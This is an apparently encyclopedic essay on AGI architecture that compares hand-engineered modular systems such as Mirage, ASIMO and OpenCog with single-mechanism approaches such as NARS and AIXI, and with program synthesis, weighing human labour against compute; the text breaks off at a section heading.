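# Hand-Built Modules and Self-Written Programs in the Design of Artificial General Intelligence

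## What the dispute is about

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and act competently across many domains, including ones its makers did not foresee. In the 2000s a small group of researchers set out to build one, but they disagreed about where to begin. Some wanted to design and write each part of the machine themselves. Some wanted one general mechanism, such as a logic or a learning rule, and expected every ability to come from it. Others wanted the machine to write most of its own programs, arguing that this would take less human labour and, eventually, less computing power.

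A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers usually divide large programs into modules. A module is a part with a specific function, which other parts use through its inputs and outputs. For example, a robot's speech recogniser takes in sound and puts out words, and the person programming the robot's replies doesn't need to know how it works. The size of a module is partly a matter of taste. Thórisson, Benko and colleagues (2004), in *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences*, use modules that are bigger than the objects in object-oriented code but smaller than a typical business application, and that communicate by posting messages on shared "blackboards". Baum (2009), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, uses the word more abstractly, for the procedure that runs when a mind or a program invokes a concept, so a module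 in this sense need not be written by hand.

An architecture is the fixed plan of the whole system, covering its parts and how they pass information and control to one another. Wang and Goertzel describe it as a blueprint in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI. They observe that AGI projects often start from a blueprint, while ordinary AI projects start from a particular problem. Hand-engineered architectures and modules are those that people design and write, rather than those that a search or training process finds.

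### A field formed against narrow AI

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build "thinking machines" comparable to the human mind. According to Wang and Goertzel, the ambitious early projects failed, including the General Problem Solver, which broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals, and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems. Mainstream researchers grew wary and turned to specific problems and single mental functions. Many researchers thought this made the field more rigorous. Dissenters replied that decades of good results on separate problems had not produced a general system, and that nobody knew how to combine the pieces.

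Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, call the product of mainstream research "narrow AI": programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or prove theorems, and do little else. They object that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If they are right, this is a problem for narrow AI and also for anyone who hopes to assemble a general mind from separately developed parts, as some AGI researchers did.

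Goertzel and Pennachin chose the name "Artificial General Intelligence" for a book they began compiling in 2001 under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something less controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested the name. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase earlier, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates its coining to 1997. Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006. A workshop that year drew around 40 researchers, according to Wang's online introduction, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated). The participants shared the conviction that intelligence was worth studying as a whole, but had no agreed definition of AGI or way to reach it.

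Annual conferences began in 2008. The call for papers for the first one, *CFP* (Klein, 2007), invited symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary, robotic, mathematical and integrative work, as well as approaches the organisers had never heard of. More than 130 people came to Memphis in March 2008, and the organisers of AGI-08 (2008) accepted 49 of 66 submitted papers. A journal started in 2009. The AGI Society's *Events* page lists the nineteenth conference, in San Francisco in July 2026.

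So there was a community, and it was a mixed one. Pennachin and Goertzel sorted the approaches to AI, general and narrow alike, under eight headings:

- symbolic
- symbolic and probability- or uncertainty-focused
- neural net-based
- evolutionary
- artificial life
- program search based
- embedded
- integrative

"Program search based" was the newest category. It grew out of work in the 1960s by the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff, Gregory Chaitin and Andrey Kolmogorov on the shortest programs that can produce given data. Researchers in this line start from a formal theory of general intelligence, define an algorithm that provably achieves it but would take impractical amounts of computing, and then look for an approximation that needs less computing and keeps some of the generality. "Integrative" covers systems that combine several of the other approaches. Pennachin and Goertzel favored this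 category and backed a system called Novamente, but they did not think modules from rival schools could simply be joined together. They thought the ideas had to share one representation of knowledge and that most of them needed reinventing. They acknowledged that nothing in the book had yet succeeded, and that researchers' hunches about their own projects were "highly chancy".

### Two questions and four positions

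The eight headings describe fairly well who was doing what, but they classify systems by different criteria. "Integrative" refers to how many kinds of mechanism a system contains, and "program search based" refers to where its programs come from. A system could easily be both, but the debate about hand-built minds has often confused the two. It helps to ask separately how many mechanisms a mind needs and who writes them.

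Later classifications mostly concern how many techniques or principles a system is built on. Wang distinguishes three strategies. Hybrid strategies develop the functions separately and then connect them, integrated strategies fix an architecture and then design modules to suit it, and unified strategies extend a single core technique step by step. In *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Florka divided systems more simply into single-principle and multiple-principle ones, and favoured the latter. Neither scheme specifies whether a person or a machine writes the code.

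Two changes of approach suggest that the questions are independent. Florka's main example is Soar, a cognitive architecture (a computer model of the mind's overall organisation) that Allen Newell conceived around a single principle and John Laird later turned into a system with several. The number of principles increased, but people still wrote them. Kristinn Thórisson spent a decade refining a method for building systems out of hand-written modules, then concluded in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009) that the method would not reach general intelligence and called for self-generated code. On this view, the mind still had a great many different mechanisms, but the system would write them instead of people.

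Crossing the two questions gives four positions, and the early AGI literature has an occupant for each.

| | People write the mechanisms | The machine writes the mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Many mechanisms** | Thórisson's modular robots | Baum and Durdanovic's evolved agents |
| **One mechanism** | Wang's NARS | A universal program searcher, which writes the rest |

Thórisson's robots, including a Honda ASIMO that plays board games with children, run on networks of hand-crafted modules for seeing, deciding and acting. The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) uses one logic for everything. Wang's *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* contrasts it with a "toolbox" of independently developed techniques. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) evolved an artificial economy in which each module earns credit for what it contributes to solving a problem. Pennachin and Goertzel's survey uses Jürgen Schmidhuber's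 OOPS as its example of a universal program searcher, which tries candidate programs in a systematic order until one solves the task.

A trained neural network is hard to classify. It consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. People write the layout of the units and the learning rule, which adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target, but nobody writes the weights themselves. The network belongs with NARS if the learning rule is what counts, because a person wrote that rule and it is the network's only mechanism. If abilities such as translating French are what count, it belongs with the program searcher, because training produced them.

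The same doubt applies to the neighbouring systems in the table. Wang likens an untaught NARS to a baby with great potential and little instinct, since all its knowledge is supposed to come from experience. Somebody also had to write the program searcher. Every system in the table relies on some hand-written code, so the authorship question only makes sense as a matter of degree, namely how much of what happens during a task that code determines.

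Wang's design determines much of how NARS reasons. Each step applies an inference rule that Wang designed, and an observer could name the rule. A neural network's learning rule leaves the intermediate steps unspecified, and training determines them. This puts the network in the right-hand column, though less clearly than the program searcher, because people fix the network's layout and training sets only its weights. Someone who cares mainly about where a system's knowledge comes from could reasonably put NARS in the right-hand column too.

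Pennachin and Goertzel noted that neural networks had inspired fewer "frontal assaults" on AGI than symbolic methods had, but neural networks later overtook the other approaches. Wang writes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has had impressive success since 2012, and objects that many people now equate AGI with large language models.

### What program synthesis is

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program that meets a specification. Given a programming language *L* and a specification *φ*, the task is to find a program *p* in *L* such that *φ(p)* is true. The specification might be a set of examples, a test or a goal. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidate programs, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark or a judge. In learned program synthesis, experience or training shapes which programs the search tries first.

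Adjusting numerical parameters is a different activity, and a toy case shows where the difference lies. Suppose the examples are that 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. Someone fitting parameters first picks a form, say the straight line *y = ax + b*, and then tunes *a* and *b*. The least-squares answer is *y = 4x − 10/3*. It misses each example by a third or two thirds, and for an input of 10 it gives about 37, where squaring gives 100. A synthesiser that searches through short arithmetic expressions soon arrives at *x × x*, which fits exactly. Tuning would have worked too if the person had started from a quadratic, but then the person would have supplied the form. (A program that merely stores the three answers also meets the specification, which is one reason to try short programs first.)

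The contrast is less clear with large networks, since a large enough set of weights can produce behaviour as intricate as any program's. But the two representations still differ in what they make easy to express. Looks and Goertzel (2009) point out in *Program Representation for General Intelligence* that traditional machine learning works with fairly flat data, such as lists of features, while much of reality consists of relations, types and hierarchies. They propose using programs to represent these.

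A self-modifying system changes the code that governs its own later behaviour. Neither program synthesis nor learning requires this. A program synthesiser can write a sorting routine without changing itself. NARS can revise any of its beliefs, but the grammar of its language, its inference rules and its way of allocating resources stay as the designer set them, because Wang thinks that changing them might destroy the system's consistency. He assigns such changes to a separate process of evolution across generations of systems.

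Other designers let the machine write or change its own code. Wang and Goertzel describe a model by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber that reasons about its own programs and changes them only when it can prove that the change helps. They also describe Thórisson's later approach, in which the designer writes a small piece of starting code, called a seed, and the system grows the rest of its architecture from it.

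### The three costs

Most of the arguments for and against these positions involve trade-offs among human labour, search compute and run compute. Human labour is the time people spend designing, writing and connecting the parts. Search compute is the computing power it takes to find a program, and run compute is the computing power the program uses each time it runs. A machine normally searches for a program once and runs it many times, so a program that took *S* to find, and takes *R* on each of *N* runs, uses *S + N × R* of computing power in total. For a hand-written program, *S* is zero, or close to it, because months of human labour replace the search.

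Thórisson objects to hand-built systems partly because they are inflexible and partly because relying on manual work limits how large and complex an architecture can get. Removing people from the process, however, increases the amount of search required. Baum cites an estimate that biological evolution ran through about 10^44 creatures, and thinks any direct attempt to imitate it is hopeless. He also thinks that assembling a program from primitive instructions without a plan requires too much search, even for a single task.

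A simple calculation shows why, and also how labour can reduce the search required. With ten instructions to choose from, there are 10^12 different programs twelve instructions long. If a library (a store of reusable program pieces) holds a hundred modules, and three of them in the right order would do the same job, there are only a million sequences to try. However, a person or an earlier search had to make those modules first.

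The amount of computation a system needs when it runs gets less attention than it deserves. One general mechanism may take little effort to write and still be slow to use, because it has to work out afresh what a specialised routine would do directly. Human intelligence, Pennachin and Goertzel observe, is general in principle, but people fall back on cumbersome methods like mathematics outside the areas where the brain has specialised circuits, such as vision and social life. Pennachin and Goertzel guess that any AGI with similarly limited resources will need specialisations too. Wang allows for something similar, since NARS is meant to use a ready-made tool where it has one and to reason only where it has none. Baum hopes to reduce computation by caching the results of modules' work so that the system need not repeat it.

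Whether a given trade between programmers' time and computation is worthwhile depends on their relative price, which isn't fixed, as well as on the algorithms. It is fairly easy to believe that self-written programs would save human labour. To save computing power as well, they would have to use so much less of it than the alternative, or run so often, that the total saving exceeds the computation used to find them.

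## Building a mind from hand-written modules

In the early 2000s Thórisson developed the Constructionist Design Methodology to make better use of programmers' time. It is a procedure for building large interactive AI systems out of modules, using as many as possible that other people have already written. LEGO bricks partly inspired it. The methodology rests on the hypothesis that a suitable combination of interacting machines, each with its own function, can model a mind. Thórisson and colleagues accept that this is controversial, but point out that practically all science since the ancient Greeks has worked by dividing problems into parts. They also agree with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought the mind was a multitude of interacting parts and described the brain as a hack.

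### How the modules communicate

The modules communicate through shared blackboards, which Thórisson later called "whiteboards". Each module posts its results to a board and receives only the types of message it subscribes to. Whoever writes a module needs to know which messages it will receive and which it should send, but can ignore the other modules' code. The board also records the messages, so a programmer can read them later to find where something went wrong.

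The first test of the full procedure was Mirage, a ghostly human figure that a user sees standing in a real room through semi-transparent glasses. Suppose the user points at the sofa and asks what it is:

1. The speech recogniser posts a message when the user starts speaking, another when the user stops, and a third containing the words.
2. A perception module inside the graphics software tracks the user's head and hand, and posts a list of the objects the user is pointing at.
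3. A second perception module subscribes to both kinds of message and matches them by their time stamps, which connects the question to the sofa. It posts the topic and what the user wants.
4. The decision module picks a reply and passes it to a scheduler, which coordinates the figure's gestures with its synthetic voice.

If the decision module can't settle on a reply, the figure asks the user to repeat the question.

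The designers start by writing scenarios like this one. They then split the system into five to ten modules, look for existing software they could use for some of them, define the messages the modules will send each other, and walk through the scenarios on paper. Next they write stubs, empty modules that print whatever they receive and send canned messages, so they can test the connections before any real module works.

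Mirage had eight modules. Five students, none of them specialising in AI, built it in nine weeks, with an estimated two person-months of work. Everything except the speech recogniser worked as planned. Some of the divisions between modules were sensible but owed more to the available software than to any theory of how a mind divides. Perception was split between two modules because the graphics software could already compute what the user was pointing at. Some of the speech synthesiser belonged in the figure's "mind", but the students put it all in the part of the program that simulated the world. The synthesiser and the simulation were in the same programming language, and the timing was easier to control there.

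### The robot and the radio host

By 2009 Thórisson had worked on much bigger systems. The one for Honda's ASIMO robot, which plays board games, combines vision, speech and gesture. It has modules for seeing, deciding and acting, as well as separate memories for places and for meanings. The modules range from a few dozen lines of code to tens of thousands.

The other example is an artificial radio host that learns when to speak. Starting too early interrupts the guest, and waiting too long leaves an awkward pause. A network of perception and decision modules follows the conversation, and a few learning modules adjust the timing to the guest as they talk. Thórisson thinks it may be the first system to have learned politeness in conversation. So a hand-built system can learn, but here people had decided in advance what it would learn and which modules would do the learning.

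Thórisson's systems for a single agent have had over 80 modules. Most were a few pages of C++ code, but two or three ran to thousands of lines. He gives no separate counts for ASIMO and the radio host. Most modules in those two systems take messages from more than two others, and removing any module breaks the system.

### The case for modules

The argument for building a general mind this way has roughly four premises:

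- Nobody has found a single principle that produces general intelligence, and there is reason to doubt that one exists.
- People can divide the work of building many parts.
- A specialised part needs less computing power than a general one doing the same job.
- The parts can work together well enough for the whole to be general.

No single author makes exactly this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the fullest case for the first premise. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of "mutually interdependent subsystems", many of which are specialised for internal functions rather than for tasks in the outside world. He compares them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and is not specialised for running down prey. Losing it would kill a person, not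 just slow their running. He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain everything about intelligence. An engineer can't work out how to build a mind from knowing that neurons implement intelligence, he argues, just as nobody can work out how to build a bicycle from knowing about atoms.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes largely from evolution, which adds to what is already there and doesn't tend towards simple, general designs. This is a good reason to expect human intelligence to be complicated, but a weaker reason to expect the same of machines, since engineers don't have to work as evolution does. Yudkowsky accepts that they may use other methods, but warns that they are likely to leave out something important. He also recognizes the problem with arguing from past failures. Early researchers failed to build intelligence without senses, but one could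 equally say that they failed to build it without two legs. To know that a part is necessary, one has to explain what it does for the other parts.

Even if a mind needs many mechanisms, people don't have to write all of them. Evolution, a fairly simple process, produced the supersystem that Yudkowsky describes. He argues separately for having people start the job, because a designer can plan several parts that are useless individually and install them together, whereas evolution can build a complex part only if each step brings an immediate advantage. He expects a successful project to begin with a crude but complete mind, whose intelligence then helps build the rest.

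Peter Voss, who was developing a prototype at the company Adaptive A.I., proposed a much shorter parts list. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, thinks a general system must be able to:

- remember and recognise patterns
- relate patterns to one another
- learn and perform actions
- evaluate feedback from its goals
- adjust its own control settings

Language and logic are missing because Voss regards them as elaborations of these abilities, a view he admits is controversial. He expects general intelligence to come from integrating the components, not from a "single, brilliant knock-out invention."

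Voss wanted engineers to write the components rather than evolve them. People can document and debug a design they have written, and several teams can work on it at once. Artificial evolution would also need a measure of general intelligence to select for, and he knew of none. But Voss's components are machinery for learning, and he wanted the system to acquire its specific skills by itself and store them in one network. In ASIMO's software, by contrast, programmers wrote the deciders and action controllers directly. Voss's design keeps the hand-written part small, and most of what the system could do would depend on how well that part learned.

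Voss also illustrates the saving in computing power with Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. With everything else equal, it would not have become champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. Goertzel had a similar thought as a teenager, when he learned that a program on the tiny computers of the time could beat him at checkers. He recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) that he could understand why some researchers suspected that human-level intelligence was "just a grab bag of narrow tricks".

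The premise about computing power is well supported for tasks that somebody foresaw, but an AGI would have no specialised module for a domain that nobody foresaw. Deep Blue's chess code would be of little help in medicine. Specialised modules can reduce the computing power an AGI needs for some of its work, but some other mechanism has to do the rest or produce new modules when the system needs them.

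### Cognitive synergy

*Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) proposes that any general intelligence with feasible computing resources needs different learning mechanisms for different kinds of memory: facts, procedures, sensory episodes, attention and goals. Most learning methods involve a search, and the number of candidates can grow rapidly, which is known as a combinatorial explosion. Goertzel argues that the mechanisms must be able to help one another overcome these explosions, and he calls this cooperation "cognitive synergy".

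*Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* describes four main methods in Novamente, the system Goertzel was building in the 2000s: a probabilistic logic that drew conclusions from uncertain facts, a program learner called MOSES that evolved procedures, a pattern miner that looked for frequent or surprising combinations, and a simulated economy that allocated attention. The methods shared a network whose nodes and links were called Atoms. Each Atom had a truth value, consisting of a probability and a weight of evidence, and scores for short-term and long-term importance. The system stored procedures as programs and could convert between programs and Atoms, so that one method could use what another had learned.

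*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a simple example of synergy. If MOSES can't find a procedure it rates as reliable, it can call on the reasoning engine, which may derive an answer from known facts. The analysis also argues that keeping all of a system's memory and processes in one piece, as some propose, invites a combinatorial explosion.

Twenty yes-or-no choices have about a million possible combinations. If the choices fall into two independent groups of ten, a system can search each group separately and try only 2,048. But if the right answer in one group depends on the answer in the other, the system may have to go back and forth between them, and in the worst case it searches the full million. This is a problem for anyone who holds both that intelligence divides into modules and that its parts are densely interdependent. Synergy is supposed to solve this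 by letting the modules help each other where their problems overlap.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make the idea precise. He proposed that synergy corresponds to an inequality between the costs of different routes to the same result. In simplified form, process *B* can usefully help process *A* when

*translate the problem for B + solve it there + translate back < continue with A alone*

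and the processes are synergetic if each can help the other in this way.

Under this definition, one could measure synergy problem by problem. Synergy depends on the combinatorial explosions being specific to one kind of memory. A reasoner that knows doors have to be opened can save a program learner much trial and error. But if the reasoner has a million facts and no quick way to find the relevant one, consulting it may take more computation than it saves. Goertzel offered his formalisation as a step towards proving theorems about synergy and intelligence, not as a proof that synergy works. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, also presents synergy as a hypothesis.

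Synergy is hard to achieve when people build modules independently. Goertzel therefore gave "low success odds" to designs that simply join modules from rival teams. He thought people had to design the parts in detail with the whole in view. In *Does the Future of AGI Lie in Cognitive Synergy?*, he compares the parts of a mind to bodily organs, which evolved to work together. AI algorithms, by contrast, come from separate communities with different theories, who tuned them for different tasks. Wang and Goertzel (2012), in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, report that most AGI researchers reject the idea of simply bundling special-purpose systems. If those researchers are right, teams can still share the work, but only after agreeing on a great deal. That would be a problem for the public repository of "plug-and-play" AI modules that Thórisson and colleagues were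 setting up in 2004.

### What OpenCog and Hyperon have demonstrated

Novamente was incomplete when Goertzel described it. It controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world, where its teachers were training it to play fetch and tag, find objects and recognise them by name. The Easter egg hunt in his paper's title was still a thought experiment. It would also require the agent to model itself and the other players. The long-term goal was to build an artificial scientist.

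OpenCog, the open-source project that followed, kept the same approach. By 2009 a partial version was controlling virtual pets and drawing new conclusions from relationships that other software had extracted from text. For Hyperon, the team kept the core theory but designed a mostly new system for greater scale, ease of use and mathematical elegance. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, and its designers hope the system will eventually improve its own code. In October 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still called Hyperon "in-progress" and its roadmap tentative, and they discussed only potential demonstrations.

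The demonstrations on record by then were simple behaviours in virtual worlds and some inference from text, along with the software platform itself. These fall far short of the general intelligence the designers were aiming for. This shortfall isn't strong evidence against synergy, since according to the theory the benefits will appear only once enough of the parts are working together. But that makes the theory difficult to test with a partial system. A more direct test would be to run the same system with and without its methods helping one another, and compare how much computing it needs.

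In 2023, the Hyperon team also predicted that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", among which they counted large language models and anything centred on them. Language models have since taken on a far wider range of tasks than the virtual pets did, so the prediction now looks less likely to be right.

### Thórisson's case against his own method

In 2004 Thórisson and colleagues wondered whether Mirage was too simple, and whether a system ten or a hundred times as complex would be disproportionately harder to build. They couldn't rule this out, but saw no sign of a limit. By 2009 Thórisson believed there was one. He reported that, after a decade of use, the method could extend to systems with millions of lines of code running on clusters of computers. But he judged the improvement over standard methods to be "at best linear", and thought general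 intelligence would require something vastly larger.

Two of Thórisson's three main complaints about hand-built systems were that manual labour limits their size and complexity, and that their parts are poorly integrated. Some mental functions, such as attention, learning and analogy, involve nearly every part of a mind, and Thórisson calls them "transversal". They are difficult to add to a system of large, closed modules that communicate only through the messages their developers foresaw. For example, a system-wide attention mechanism would have to direct computing power to any part of the system, including its own operation, but it cannot reach the internals of a commercial speech recogniser.

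The third complaint is inflexibility. The middleware could reroute messages at any moment, but the modules depended on particular data formats, so the designers could make little use of this ability. A module could not change its inputs and outputs much beyond what its programmer had prescribed. The system could therefore learn particular things, such as when to speak, but could not develop a new architecture as it gained experience.

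Size also makes the other problems worse. Modules interact in complicated and sometimes infrequent ways that their developers struggle to understand, and Thórisson says these "interaction problems" grow exponentially with the system's size. He adds that anyone who has tried to run more than five or six medium-sized software systems together knows how badly the standard methods scale.

Thórisson concluded that researchers needed a different kind of methodology. In "constructionist" AI, people design the architecture and write the modules, whereas a "constructivist" system grows from a seed as it interacts with its environment. The term "constructivist" alludes to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who emphasised that intelligent beings acquire their knowledge for themselves. Thórisson puts nearly all existing AI methods in the constructionist category, whatever their theory of the mind.

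In the 2014 interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson told Luke Muehlhauser that he had first tried to extend his old method, which had worked very well for complex systems such as ASIMO's software and economic simulations. But it didn't solve the problem of how a system could deal with unforeseen tasks after leaving the lab, without its designers stepping in. He called the method, and all others like it, "grossly insufficient" for this purpose. His group went on to build AERA, a system meant to expand its own abilities from a seed.

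### How well the objections hold up

The complaint about size is weaker than it looks, because hand-written software can be very large. Some operating systems run to tens of millions of lines, and Thórisson grants that his method can reach millions. There must be some limit to how much code people can write, but the argument only works if general intelligence requires more. Thórisson calls this an "operating assumption". He supports it by listing what existing systems lacked, such as robustness and growth from childhood to adulthood, and infers a need for "exponentially larger systems". But a missing ability might require only a short piece of code that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers who work on a single general mechanism hope to find such code.

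The number of module pairs grows quadratically rather than exponentially, from 28 with eight modules, as in Mirage, to 3,160 with 80. Interactions grow exponentially if any combination of active modules might behave in its own way, since 80 modules have about 10^24 possible combinations. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Typed messages and subscriptions are meant to keep most modules from affecting one another directly, and how well this works depends on the design. Self-written code doesn't eliminate interactions either. Thórisson proposes systems with hundreds of thousands of tiny components, which could interact in far more ways than 80 modules can. He hopes that a machine will be able to understand and rearrange small components with simple rules, whereas large ones would take too much intelligence to understand. That may be right, but he acknowledged that the principles for building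 and debugging such systems still needed a lot of work.

Poor integration seems to come more from closing modules off from each other than from writing them by hand. Novamente's designers wrote its attention mechanism by hand, and it can update the importance of every Atom in the system because the learning methods share one network, so less is hidden inside each method. However, everyone who writes a learning method has to use the same representation, which makes it harder to divide the work or use other people's software.

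Inflexibility is the most serious of the three. A collection of prescribed skills won't cover unforeseen situations, however large it is. This gives Thórisson a strong reason not to write every skill by hand, but a weaker one for thinking that the system must rewrite its own architecture. Voss's proposed system would acquire new skills through a fixed set of learning components, and NARS is meant to learn from experience while its inference rules stay the same. Trained neural networks have also acquired many different skills without redesigning their own architecture.

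### Problems small enough for a student

Thórisson also argues that the field kept building small, separate systems because researchers cut the problem of intelligence into pieces that a student or a small team could solve within a few years. They chose the pieces with possible applications in mind and had little theory to guide them. As a result, no project covered the functions that involve the whole mind. He finds this approach understandable in companies, which need predictable solutions to well-defined problems, but harder to excuse in universities.

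Yudkowsky had similarly observed in 2002 that AI researchers kept reusing techniques that a person could implement without much existing machinery, such as search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms. He guessed that more elaborate designs went unused partly because nobody could rebuild them in an afternoon. Mirage also partly fits this pattern, since the students built it in the last third of a semester, although its purpose was to combine separate pieces.

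The sociological explanation shows why researchers ended up with separate pieces, but not whether the pieces could fit together. Thórisson is pessimistic about this because theories of separate parts may differ in scope and underlying assumptions, even if each works well by itself. He notes that physicists and chemists did combine their theories, though it took centuries. If the trouble is mainly that the teams were small and uncoordinated, a larger team with a shared design might succeed with hand-written modules. The explanation therefore supports better organisation at least as much as it supports self-written code.

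## Building a mind on one general mechanism

Researchers who wanted a single mechanism agreed that general intelligence needn't come from dozens of hand-written modules, but they agreed on little else. Pei Wang designed a logic by hand. Marcus Hutter wrote down a formula that no computer can evaluate. Others hoped that one learning rule and a great deal of data would be enough. These proposals require very different amounts of human labour and computing power, so the success of one would be little evidence that the other two will work.

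### A logic for a system that never knows enough

Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and time, must accept new tasks at any moment, and may not already have a method for them. Wang would call a problem ordinary computer science if the system already had a method for it and enough time to run it.

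Like Goertzel, Wang doubts that functions developed separately will fit together. He accepts modules at the boundary of the system, for the senses or for language, but wants one mechanism at the core. He suggests that making the whole may even be easier than making a part, since people can grow a tree but can't produce a leaf by itself. The analogy somewhat understates the difficulty, because evolution supplied the tree's seed, whereas Wang had to write the starting code for his system, NARS.

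NARS stores beliefs as statements such as *robin → bird*, which means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. Each statement carries two numbers. If *w⁺* is the amount of evidence in favour and *w* is the total amount of evidence, then *NARS as an AGI* defines them as:

*frequency f = w⁺ / w*

*confidence c = w / (w + k)*

The designer chooses the constant *k*, which is 1 in what follows. Nine observations, all favourable, give a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. With further observations, the confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it, so new evidence can always change a belief.

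Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, works through an example that starts from beliefs like these:

- *robin → bird* ⟨1.0, 0.9⟩
- *bird → animal* ⟨1.0, 0.9⟩

The deduction rule joins the two statements through the term they share and produces *robin → animal*. *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) gives the arithmetic. The new frequency is the product of the old frequencies, and the new confidence is the product of all four numbers:

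*f = 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0*

*c = 1.0 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.81*

The evidence for the conclusion is as favourable as the evidence for its premises, but there is less of it. A confidence of 0.81 is equivalent to about 4.3 observations, compared with nine for each premise. If NARS is also given the statement that Tweety is a robin, with the same values as the premises, it can conclude that Tweety is an animal, but the confidence drops to 0.73.

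Other rules allow weaker inferences. If Tweety is a robin and Tweety is yellow, NARS concludes by induction that robins are yellow, with a confidence of only 0.45. When beliefs conflict, the revision rule pools their evidence. Suppose NARS receives nine observations' worth of evidence that Tweety is *not* an animal. The earlier conclusion was worth about 2.7 observations in favour, so the frequency becomes 2.7 / 11.7, or 0.23, and the confidence rises to 0.92. Later steps weaken the beliefs behind the earlier conclusion, and even the original statement that birds are animals falls to a frequency of 0.93.

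Wang regards all this as learning as well as reasoning, and NARS has no separate learning algorithm. At each step it selects a concept, then a task and a belief to combine, favouring those with a high priority, and it adjusts the priorities with experience. Nobody fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and NARS may handle the same problem differently the second time.

Whether this is one mechanism depends on how one counts. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) describes a single core technique but presents the logic in nine layers, most of which add new grammar and inference rules. The later layers cover actions and sensor control. People write all of the layers, and the work isn't finished. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) analyses a paradox in the theory of how NARS reasons about goals and proposes an extension to fix it. Still, if the approach works, the labour shouldn't grow with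 the number of skills the system acquires, which is its main advantage over a collection of hand-written modules.

There isn't much evidence yet that the logic is enough. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning problems translated into programs for ONA, a practical version of NARS. The benchmark includes a problem only if ONA's answer matched the known one. This is a sensible way to check the translations, but it removes the cases that would show how often ONA fails.

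### A formula for the ideal agent

Whereas Wang started from the assumption that computing power is scarce, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumed it was unlimited and asked what the best possible agent would do with it. He pointed out that AI still wouldn't be trivial. Unlimited computing would make perfect chess easy, but it wouldn't tell anyone how to drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem precisely. With his agent, AIXI, he proposed both a definition of the AI problem and a way to solve it.

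The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it doesn't know. AIXI therefore considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, drops those that contradict its history so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It then looks for the policy *p*, a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, that maximises

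*Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)*

The sum runs over all the remaining programs *q*. *ℓ(q)* is the length of *q* in bits, and *V(p, q)* is the future reward the policy would earn if *q* were the true environment. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter program counts eight times as much. One action earns a reward of 1 if the short program is right, another earns 10 if the long program is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. AIXI picks the second action because its weighted reward is 10, against 8 for the first. The agent favours simple hypotheses, but a large enough reward can lead it to act on a complicated one.

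No computer can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing the next observation. No general procedure can identify all the programs that do this, so a computer could never confirm that it had found them all.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can converge on the choices of AIXI as originally defined, however long it runs. One obstacle is that two actions might have exactly the same value, and it is hard to tell a tie from a tiny difference. The original way of adding up rewards over an infinite future is another. If the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and rewards are added up differently, an algorithm can approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how long it needs to run.

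Hutter's practical compromise, AIXItl, considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. It needs computing time on the order of *t × 2^l*. For programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, *2^l* is already about 10^30. Universal program searchers need computing time that grows exponentially in a similar way.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, in the sense that it does best on average across possible worlds. It can still fail in a particular world. In his example, the agent's first move leads permanently to heaven or to hell, with no clue as to which, so whatever the agent does, there is a possible world in which it loses everything. The average weights each world by the length of its program, which depends on the programming language. Hutter expected the choice of language to matter only slightly, but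 later proofs, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises, show that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. AIXI therefore depends on somebody's decision about what counts as simple, even though it starts with no knowledge of any domain.

AIXI shows that generality doesn't logically require many mechanisms. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is a system of specialised subsystems, and Goertzel argues that it needs several learning methods. Both arguments are better understood as claims about minds with limited computing power, and AIXI doesn't refute those claims.

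### One learning rule and the example of the brain
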